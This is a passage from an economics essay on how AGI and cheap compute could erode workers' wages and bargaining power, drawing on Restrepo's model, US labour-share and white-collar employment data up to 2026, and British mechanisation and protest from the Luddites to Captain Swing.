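Land and energy might well be scarce. The workers in the valley would need both, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the wood before people got to the forest. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and other scarce resources, and that wages and income from land combined would still rise. But a rise in the total may not help people who own no land.

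The proof also compares pay after AGI with pay in an economy where machines do no work at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't show whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the repair firm they would lose, because the repairer earns 200 with unlimited diagnosis and no robots, but the two employees' total pay drops to 111 when robots arrive.

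Some workers can also lose when total pay rises, as the diagnostician does when pay for that job falls from 50 to 22. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay people less than their work adds to output. The model rules this out by assuming competitive markets.

If AI also does science, pay can keep growing. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and people's work is worth a fixed number of those units. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and technology improves by 10%. By Restrepo's equations, wages then grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. People get steadily richer while their share of income approaches zero, so their disempowerment is almost entirely relative.

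### What a strike would cost

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Under the labour-share limit, if half of all workers stopped when total compute was 10²⁷ and each person's work was equivalent to 10¹⁶ of it, output would fall by less than 4%. If total compute was 10³⁰, output would fall by 0.004%.

Individual employers would have even less to fear from a strike. Before AI, a strike by the repairer cost the firm its whole output of 100 and saved it only 50 in pay. After AI, a strike costs the firm 89 in output and saves it 89 in pay, so the firm loses nothing.

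Workers could still influence institutions by voting or by owning compute. How much influence they have depends on who owns the compute and how governments tax it.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How people reach this position depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do both tasks but compute is scarce, the repair firm uses its first units of compute for diagnosis. As the firm adds compute, the diagnostician's pay gradually falls from 50 to 22, while the repairer's gradually rises from 50 to 89 and stops there.

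If compute becomes plentiful before anyone builds a working repair robot, the change is abrupt. With 9,900 units of compute, all used for diagnosis, output is 198 and the repairer earns 196. On the day the robots start working, output rises to about 2,300 and the repairer's pay falls to 89. The diagnostician's pay rises from almost nothing to 22, because the robots' need for compute makes it valuable again.

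Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because a shortage of compute limits automation in some kinds of work and a lack of good enough AI limits it in others. Workers would have a better chance to organise in a gradual transition, because their pay would start to fall while employers still partly depended on them.

### Comparative advantage

Kulveit objected to relying on comparative advantage because the owner of a busy AI system can start another copy. Restrepo accepts that compute is scarce at any given moment, so using it for one job means giving up another. Comparative advantage still doesn't reserve any essential work for people, because compute grows faster than the population.

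Restrepo's slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, illustrate this with bread and wine. Suppose AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread increases but the supply of wine does not, and eventually another bottle of wine is worth so much bread that AI should make wine too. David Ricardo's original theory of trade allows for this, since it implies only that at least one of two countries specialises. A large country trading with a small one may produce both goods and set their relative price.

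Comparative advantage still determines which work people do. Someone who could do either job in the repair firm would choose repairs, which save four times as much compute and pay four times as much. This protects workers' incomes somewhat, but it doesn't slow automation or make anyone hard to replace.

### The rising price of compute

Citadel Securities is right that the price of compute would slow automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than firms use now. The more workers firms replaced, the more they would bid up the price of compute, and they would stop replacing people in any task where compute cost more than a person.

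Citadel's Frank Flight develops the point in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, because an AI agent keeps rereading a lengthening record of its own work. A task ten times as complex would then take a hundred times as much compute. Flight also mentions that Uber's technology chief had used up the company's AI budget by mid-April, which suggests spending at 3.5 times the planned rate. This is good evidence that Uber underestimated how much AI its staff would use, but it doesn't show that the AI cost more than people would have for the same work.

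Restrepo's model partly supports Citadel. In the model, wages stay above zero because compute is scarce, and the most valuable uses of AI come first. Restrepo calculates that science should have priority early on, which could keep AI out of much of the economy for a while. But as the supply of compute grows over a gradual transition, its price falls.

Prices so far have moved strongly against Citadel's argument. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of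 Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

At that rate, a task for which AI costs a hundred times as much as a person becomes cheaper to do with AI in under two years. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year, so most of the rest must come from models that need less compute for the same result. The price of a unit of compute would have to rise roughly ninefold every year to cancel out that reduction in compute.

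The 13-fold figure may not apply to all work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one. All of these tests consist of well-defined problems, and the prices measured on them leave out the cost of fitting AI into a workplace. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

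They also doubt that compute can keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. AI chips have not had that slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while demand for chips still exceeded supply.

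The brake is therefore probably strongest for long, complicated tasks in the next few years. High prices also weaken it over time by encouraging companies to build more data centres. It could last only if something kept them from adding enough compute, such as a shortage of electricity or a physical limit on chips.

### A preference for people

Some buyers may prefer a human even when AI does the job equally well. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, expect buyers to pay a premium for three kinds of human work: personal attention, as in therapy and teaching; objects valued for who made them; and professional judgement that someone takes responsibility for.

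Fairly good evidence suggests that people value objects and art more when humans make them. McGurk and Khachaturov cite studies in which a "handmade" label made products seem more valuable and a human author's name raised the value of identical works. In an auction experiment, people paid much less for art when they believed AI had played even a small part in it.

These studies measure what people will pay while human work is still common, so they can't show whether the preference would survive decades of excellent AI. Some users already form emotional bonds with AI companions. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that industrialisation mostly lowered skilled artisans' earnings rather than making their work a luxury. Buyers would also need proof of who made something, since Epoch AI reports that people recognise images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

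Even a small preference for human workers could support many people if it lasted. If output grew to a hundred times today's level and the owners of compute spent 1% of their income on services performed by people, that spending would equal today's entire output, which is more than all of today's wages. No amount of compute could replace these workers, so Restrepo's first premise would fail, and the economy would resemble those in which some essential tasks still need people.

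Most of that money would have to come from the owners of compute. Workers can buy services from one another, but a nurse who hires a human tutor at her own hourly wage spends an hour's pay on each lesson, while an AI tutor costs her almost nothing. Such purchases also only move existing wages between workers. For workers' incomes to grow with the economy, the owners would have to keep spending a steady share of their compute income on human work.

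That spending might go to very few people. Restrepo argues that even an art form everybody considered priceless would support growing wages only for a select few, and that culture decides who they are. Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia, for example. McGurk and Khachaturov also expect high prices but a limited number of livelihoods. They add that women, migrants and people on low incomes, who do much of today's care work, might not receive the premium.

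Human service also gives people little leverage over their customers. If a singer refuses to perform, the owner of a data centre loses some entertainment but no income. Licensed professionals are an exception as long as the law requires their approval for a treatment or a bridge, because they can refuse to give it. But legislators can repeal that requirement if it becomes too expensive or if enough voters come to trust the machines.

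## The American labour share and office jobs up to 2026

In Restrepo's model, the labour share approaches zero as compute grows. The American labour share has fallen for most of this century and reached a record low in 2026, and the number of white-collar jobs has been falling since 2023. If displacement triggers market feedbacks that slow it, these figures might already show their effects. So far they show a few hints at most, and nobody knows how much of either decline AI has caused.

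### How to measure the labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) defines the labour share as the compensation a sector pays its workers divided by the current value of its output. The Bureau usually reports the share for businesses other than farms. Labour income is harder to measure for self-employed people. A plumber who makes $80,000 earns part of it by working and part by owning a van and tools, and nobody records the split. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees.

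Taxes also affect the measured labour share. The economist Joel Prakken argues, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), that taxes on production and imports should be left out of the total when calculating the share, because neither workers nor owners receive them. Suppose a sector's output is worth $100, of which workers get $56 and owners get $44. If new tariffs add $2 to the price, the official share falls from 56% to 54.9%, even though workers and owners still get the same amounts. This correction matters more now because American customs duties have surged recently.

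Cloud computing makes it harder to compare labour shares across industries. Suppose a law firm takes in $100, pays $60 in wages and keeps $40. It then replaces $20 worth of staff with an AI subscription that costs $10. Statisticians subtract the subscription from the firm's output, as they do with other services it buys, so its labour share falls from 60% to 44% ($40 out of $90). The $10 is counted as the software industry's income. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Is Software Eating the World?* that researchers who look for AI's income in the industries that use AI will miss some of it.

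### From 1987 to 2026

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, put the American labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. They credit the Bureau, but its nonfarm series has never been that high. The peak since 1947 was 66.2%, at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. So the figures for 1987 and 2019 must come from another series, and we can't simply continue them with the Bureau's nonfarm figures:

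| Quarter | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Q4 1960 | 66.2% |
| Q1 2000 | 63.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 53.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.8% |

The figure for 2000 comes from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), the one for 2025 from Fortune (2026), and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter of 2026, the share in the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, fell at an annual rate of 2.9%. If the nonfarm share fell equally fast, it was about 52.4% that quarter.

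Most of the decline happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Bureau's figure had dropped to between 54% and 57% by about 2010 and mostly stayed there for the next fifteen years. Prakken's tax-adjusted share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 and did not fall further between then and the first quarter of 2026.

The drop in the second quarter came too late for Prakken's analysis, but it doesn't look much like automation either. The labour share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour, which depends on both productivity and prices. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% that quarter and productivity at 1.4%, so the share would have held steady if prices had risen at 1.2%. But pay adjusted for consumer prices fell at a rate of 3.3%, so those prices were rising at about 6%. The share fell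 mainly because prices rose faster than pay. If firms had been replacing people with AI on a large scale, productivity should have grown faster.

Early figures also change. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau later revised this to 53.7%, a difference almost half as large as the second-quarter drop. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, Josh Bivens finds that profits' share of income at corporations outside finance rose by five percentage points between 2019 and 2023, but that workers regained two of those points in 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI. Profits have grown strongly since, though, and Crosby reports that they rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

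### Machines, trade, market power and unions

Automation is only one explanation for the long decline in the labour share. Autor and Kausik also list globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Globalisation can lower the share when American firms move labour-intensive work, such as sewing clothes, abroad and keep the more profitable design and branding at home.

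Market power lowers the labour share by raising prices. Suppose a bakery sells $100 worth of bread and pays $60 in wages. When its only competitor closes, it raises prices by 10% and sells just as much bread. Its labour share drops from 60% to about 55%, with the same staff and ovens. The national share can also fall without any firm's own share changing, if firms with low shares grow faster than the rest. If two equally sized firms pay 70% and 40% of their output to workers, the average is 55%. When the firm paying 40% grows to three times the size of the other, the average falls to 47.5%.

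Weaker unions reduce the share of income that workers can demand, and Phillips writes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last five years. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* also blames President Trump's immigration policy and corporate tax cuts. The tax cuts are a poor explanation, because the labour share counts profits before corporate income tax. Fewer immigrants should, if anything, make workers scarcer and raise their pay.

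These causes overlap, and the national figure doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, software that lets one retailer run thousands of shops both automates work and creates market power. The cause matters for whether the labour share would recover. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the share recovers because automation encourages the invention of new tasks for people, but new tasks would do little to reverse a fall caused by market power.

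### New work and cheaper machines

In their model, labour that is cheap relative to its output slows automation and encourages reinstatement. By this measure, American labour has been getting cheaper for a quarter of a century. The plateau in the labour share after 2010 might mean that this feedback had stabilised the share at a lower level, as the model allows, but slower globalisation could equally explain it.

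Some evidence suggests that AI has created new work. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) reports that The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about one million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI.

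Both sources report more new jobs than lost ones, but their numbers differ widely. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 3% would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times The Economist's figure for layoffs. Employers may hide that AI was the reason for a layoff, and workers may blame AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. Official statistics are little help because they don't reliably capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out.

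Even a reliable count wouldn't establish that reinstatement is a market feedback that slows disempowerment. It would be one only if firms were creating the new jobs because displacement had made people cheaper to hire. Some of the new jobs may also be temporary. One of the survey's examples is labelling data for AI systems, which AI might well learn to do.

The share could also steady because machines get cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

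AI's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (wage ÷ price of AI)^(σ − 1).

Suppose firms spend $4 on AI for every $60 they spend on labour, and the price of AI relative to wages then falls to a quarter of its previous level. If σ is 0.5, firms use more AI but spend less on it, only $2 for every $60 spent on labour. If σ is 1.5, they use so much more AI that their spending on it rises to $8 for every $60. Prakken expects something like the second case, because AI agents can replace certain workers almost perfectly.

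The evidence from past machines is mixed. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income fell as they got cheaper, but Bontadini and colleagues report a rising share for software. A share can rise even with σ below 1, because the "constant" goes up whenever machines take over new tasks. Cheaper AI therefore protects the labour share only if AI doesn't spread to new tasks too quickly. Firms also adapt slowly, so today's prices will probably end up affecting shares more than they have so far, in whichever direction.

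### How wages can rise while the share falls

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 55% but raises output per worker from $100 to $120, the wage rises from $60 to $66.

Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both workers and machines doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Suppose, for example, that each worker has 10 units of capital and output per worker is 10^(1 − labour share).

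| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 43% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 1.3 |

At a labour share of 100%, the economy doesn't use its machines. As it uses them more, output at first grows faster than the labour share shrinks, so wages rise. Below 43%, workers lose more from their smaller share than they gain from higher output.

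Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above the level at which wages would be highest in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They estimate that a 1% fall in the American share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%, and they attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6%.

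These estimates are less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest, because they depend on the unit used to count capital. If we count capital in tens in the example above, each worker has 1 unit instead of 10. Output per worker is then 1 whatever the labour share, so wages fall whenever the share falls. The formula assumes that the general level of technology stays fixed while the share changes, and switching units changes what "fixed" means. Autor and Kausik count capital in dollars or euros per hour of work, but nothing in the theory favours that choice. The theorem still holds, but the claim that rich countries are above their best share is much less secure.

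The result also holds only if new technology or additional capital caused the fall in the labour share. If firms gained market power instead, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Even when the result holds, only the average wage has to rise, and some workers may lose. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, similarly finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labour very easily, which in the model requires an elasticity of substitution well above the usual estimates. However, those estimates mostly describe older machines.

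The favourable pattern did not hold in the four quarters to mid-2026, when the labour share fell and real hourly pay fell by 0.1%. Even if wages had risen, this would not have slowed automation, as the repair firm example showed.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report compared US white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. According to the summary in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have on the old trend. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

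The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, the gap is about 0.4 million. It is more certain that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But employers had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates have risen since. The report's researchers accept that both may have contributed to the fall.

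They also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share had hardly changed. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the 1.5 million, because higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously hit beginners in those industries in particular.

The 4.4 million other jobs fit a pattern that Bivens describes. When productivity grows in one sector, that sector tends to employ fewer people, but its products get cheaper, and customers spend the money they save elsewhere. This protects total employment without bringing back the office jobs, and it helps people keep some leverage. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, who argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments,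 because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, using monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers was stable. Lee (2026), in *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가*, reports that the gap for young workers had grown to 19% by August 2026.

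A relative fall of 16% compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in the others, so it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. If young people's employment fell from 100 to 92 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 110 in the others, the relative fall would be 16%, but only 8% of the exposed jobs would be gone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm. If a bank froze all hiring because interest rates rose, the freeze would affect both junior analysts and junior cashiers, so it would cancel out when the two groups were compared. The result also held when the researchers excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work rather than helping people do it, a pattern that a general downturn wouldn't easily explain.

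Timing is the best argument against blaming AI. Lee cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT existed. AI can't have started that decline, though it may have prolonged it. Higher interest rates could also make a firm cut junior analysts more than junior cashiers, and controlling for the firm wouldn't remove this effect. Bivens adds that the job market for young graduates was exceptionally good in the early 2020s and that unemployment later rose for everyone.

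The supply of graduates may matter too. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, says that the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that need one. He thinks AI also plays a part before it can do the work, because employers see little point in training a graduate for a job they expect to automate soon. Kulveit and colleagues feared a similar mechanism, in which expecting automation creates a shortage of trained people.

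South Korea shows a similar split by age. Lee reports that it lost 285,000 jobs for young people between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. The same industries added 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties. Korea's shrinking youth population explains some of the loss, but the proportion of young people with jobs also fell by one percentage point in the year to August 2026. American tariffs or immigration policy can't easily explain the Korean figures, although interest rates rose in both countries and could be part of the cause.

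Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but they don't show that it has reduced total employment.

### Whether any brake is visible

The theory of weak links predicts that scarce human work will gain value, so pay should be rising in jobs that AI can't do. Average real pay isn't rising, but the average could hide gains for some workers, such as electricians.

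Pay in the jobs exposed to AI is more revealing. The feedback Acemoglu and Restrepo describe slows automation only if people become cheaper to hire, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly by employing fewer young workers and hardly at all by paying them less. If a junior programmer costs as much as before while AI keeps getting cheaper, firms have no new reason to choose the programmer. The fall in wages that would slow automation may therefore be missing in the jobs where displacement seems to have begun.

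Lost demand would act as a brake if firms adopted AI more slowly where their customers had lost income. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of companies in last year's McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% said this year that it had. This shortfall is more likely a delay than a brake, since nothing in the survey answers links it to lost customers. The displacement is also too small to test the idea, because the 700,000 lost office jobs are less than half a percent of American employment and other sectors more than replaced them.

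The feedbacks that slow displacement may also be weaker when firms cut hiring than when they make mass layoffs. A graduate who never gets an office job never had an office salary, so their spending doesn't fall as a laid-off worker's would, and they have no colleagues to strike with. Existing employees keep their pay, and the firm can shrink by not replacing those who leave.

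## Mechanisation and protest in Britain, 1780–1850

The American job losses since 2023 are too small and too recent to test most of the feedbacks. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, machines took over entire trades, and the consequences unfolded over several generations. Real wages hardly grew for decades, but the machines kept spreading. Riots slowed their spread, at least in some places and for a while, and also helped to change who could vote.

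### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, names the period after him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The gap was widest in the early 19th century, when the famous inventions first affected the whole economy:

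| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. The inventions made workers more productive, but only if someone also paid for mills, machines and housing in the growing towns. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2, so neither could easily replace the other. Capital was the weak link, like the repairer in the repair firm, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Profits' share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%.

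High profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. On average, workers saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. When profits and rents each made up 20% of national income, the country saved just under 7% of its income. With profits at 40% and rents at 10%, it saved just over 9%. By the middle of the century, owners had accumulated enough capital to keep pace with technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity. Labour's share was back at about 60% by 1900.

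This feedback restored wages without slowing mechanisation. Wages recovered because owners built more and needed people to run everything they built. AI could remove that need for people. In Restrepo's model, once machines can do all work, adding more of them does not change wages.

The pause in wage growth is also some evidence against relying on lost consumer demand to slow disempowerment. Output kept growing while wages stagnated, partly because owners invested more of the country's income. But it is a weak test, because wages stayed flat while the population roughly doubled, so workers as a group had more to spend in 1840 than in 1780.

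Population growth also held wages back. When Allen simulates the same inventions without it, the pause in wage growth disappears, because owners have fewer additional workers to equip. Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces it without any of these. He set the model's parameters to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860, which guaranteed a fit in those years but not the correct timing in between.

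### The dispute over wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks the pause hardly happened. He estimates that manual workers' real incomes rose much more than output per person, so workers gained more than owners did. The disagreement is largely about prices. Nobody measured the cost of living at the time, so historians reconstruct it from records of bread, rent and clothing prices. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but thinks other parts are worse than the older figures, and an index that combines the best of both is much closer to the older index. Even Clark's wage series shows a milder pause.

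Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers made became cheaper relative to the things they bought. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings a yard, and earns 10 shillings. If productivity doubles and the price of cloth halves, the weaver makes 20 yards, which still sell for 20 shillings in total, and still earns 10. Labour's share stays at 50%, and the weaver's family can buy twice as much cloth as before, but no more bread if its price hasn't changed.

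Crafts concludes that Britain in this period is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share of income. Allen had earlier calculated the shares in the prices of the time and found that labour's fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Allen and Crafts agree that living standards grew slowly, so this is fairly well established, but how much income shifted from workers to owners is much less certain.

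### The handloom weavers

National averages do not show how workers who competed directly with machines fared. In the late 18th century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, which raised demand for the weavers who turned it into cloth on handlooms at home. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the early models worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Weavers' pay had already begun to fall by then, largely because the trade was easy to learn and too many people had entered it. A cotton weaver who earned over 20 shillings a week around 1800 earned about 6 shillings by 1830. Food had become cheaper since the wars, so weavers' living standards fell by less than their pay, but the fall was still large.

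The handloom weavers stayed in business by accepting low pay. If a merchant can have a piece of cloth woven by hand for 10 shillings or by power loom for 8, the weavers can keep the work by accepting 7. When a better loom brings the cost down to 5 shillings, they have to accept 4, and so on until they can't live on what they earn.

By the usual estimates, the number of power looms in Britain roughly quadrupled in the 1820s, from about 14,000 to 55,000, yet the country still had some 240,000 cotton handloom weavers at the end of that decade. Their numbers collapsed only later, to perhaps 40,000 by 1850, when there were about 250,000 power looms.

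Cheap labour probably slowed the adoption of machines. The essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* summarises Allen's broader argument that businesses adopted many of the great inventions only where wages were high and energy and capital were cheap. Allen also points out that by the late 19th century Britain and America used power looms, while poorer countries still wove by hand. Technical faults also held back the early power looms, so we can't attribute the whole delay to low wages.

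This is the feedback from cheap labour in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. It may have given the weavers an extra decade or two, but only because they accepted the loss of most of their income. The delay lasted that long because looms improved slowly. AI has been getting cheaper so much faster that the wages of people competing with it would very soon be unable to fall any further.

The weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. A minimum would have protected the income of those who kept their work, but it would also have made the power loom profitable sooner.

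### The Luddites

Other workers attacked the machines. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The frames were not new, and the knitters mainly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, destroyed shearing frames that did their job. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms.

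The government treated machine-breaking as an insurrection. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties during the war against Napoleon. In January 1813, the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a time, but the croppers lost completely. By one contemporary count, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the croppers had no work and many others had too little. The croppers had been few, well paid and concentrated in one district. That made them easy to organise but also easy for the army to find, and their employers could save a lot by replacing them.

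### Captain Swing

The next rising was much larger. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England spent much of the winter threshing (beating grain out of the husks), which could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and smashed machines, often after sending the farmer a threatening letter signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out.

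Bad harvests, low wages and resentment of the poor laws also contributed to the riots, so it isn't obvious how much the machines mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines described in agricultural surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6% of those without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

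That comparison could mislead in either direction, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided the machines, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil made no clear difference to unrest. The result makes it likely that the machines were an important cause of the riots, though wheat-growing parishes might have had some other reason to riot in 1830, such as the poor harvest.

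By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.4 more riots, which seems too many, probably because most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the newspapers had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If about one machine in nine left a record, each actual machine led to about 0.7 more riots.

Machines caused less unrest where people could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. Labourers near a centre could move to a town instead of rioting. This suggests that the economic and political brakes partly replace each other, since new jobs make displacement less harmful but also reduce resistance to it.

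### Whether riots slowed the threshing machine

An earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. This is the most direct evidence from the period that displaced people slowed mechanisation by force. But Caprettini and Voth left the result out of the main text of the published article, and areas with riots may have differed from others in ways that also discouraged mechanisation. For example, labourers in those areas were probably unusually poor and therefore cheap to hire.

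Still, the result is plausible, because farmers had little to lose by giving up the machines. Hand threshing was cheaper than machine threshing for oats and barley, and even for wheat a machine saved work in winter, when labourers had little else to do. Farmers also paid the local tax that supported unemployed labourers, so a farmer who stopped hiring threshers still paid part of their keep. (Firms in the *AI Layoff Trap* model can leave nearly all of this cost to others.) One Oxfordshire farmer had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig the fields with spades instead of ploughing them.

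Some magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, until the Home Secretary told them to stop giving this advice. Yorkshire mill owners had far more to gain from their machines than farmers did, and defended them with armed guards. The threat of arson therefore seems to have deterred farmers because their decision about using the machines was already close. It only delayed mechanical threshing, since steam threshing spread widely in the second half of the century.

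### The riots and the Reform Act

The riots may have had a larger effect on Parliament. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of their own. Of the two main factions in Parliament, the Whigs wanted to give these cities seats and let more property owners vote, while the Tories opposed this. The Whigs formed a government in November 1830, as the riots peaked, and their reform bill passed a vote in the Commons the following March by 302 to 301. They then called an election, effectively a referendum on reform, and won it comfortably.

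Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots influenced that result. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 km and compared the number with the share of seats that reformers won. On average, reformers' share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Each riot nearby added about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for 4.5 points, or a third of the increase. (Aidt and Franck themselves put it at about half.)

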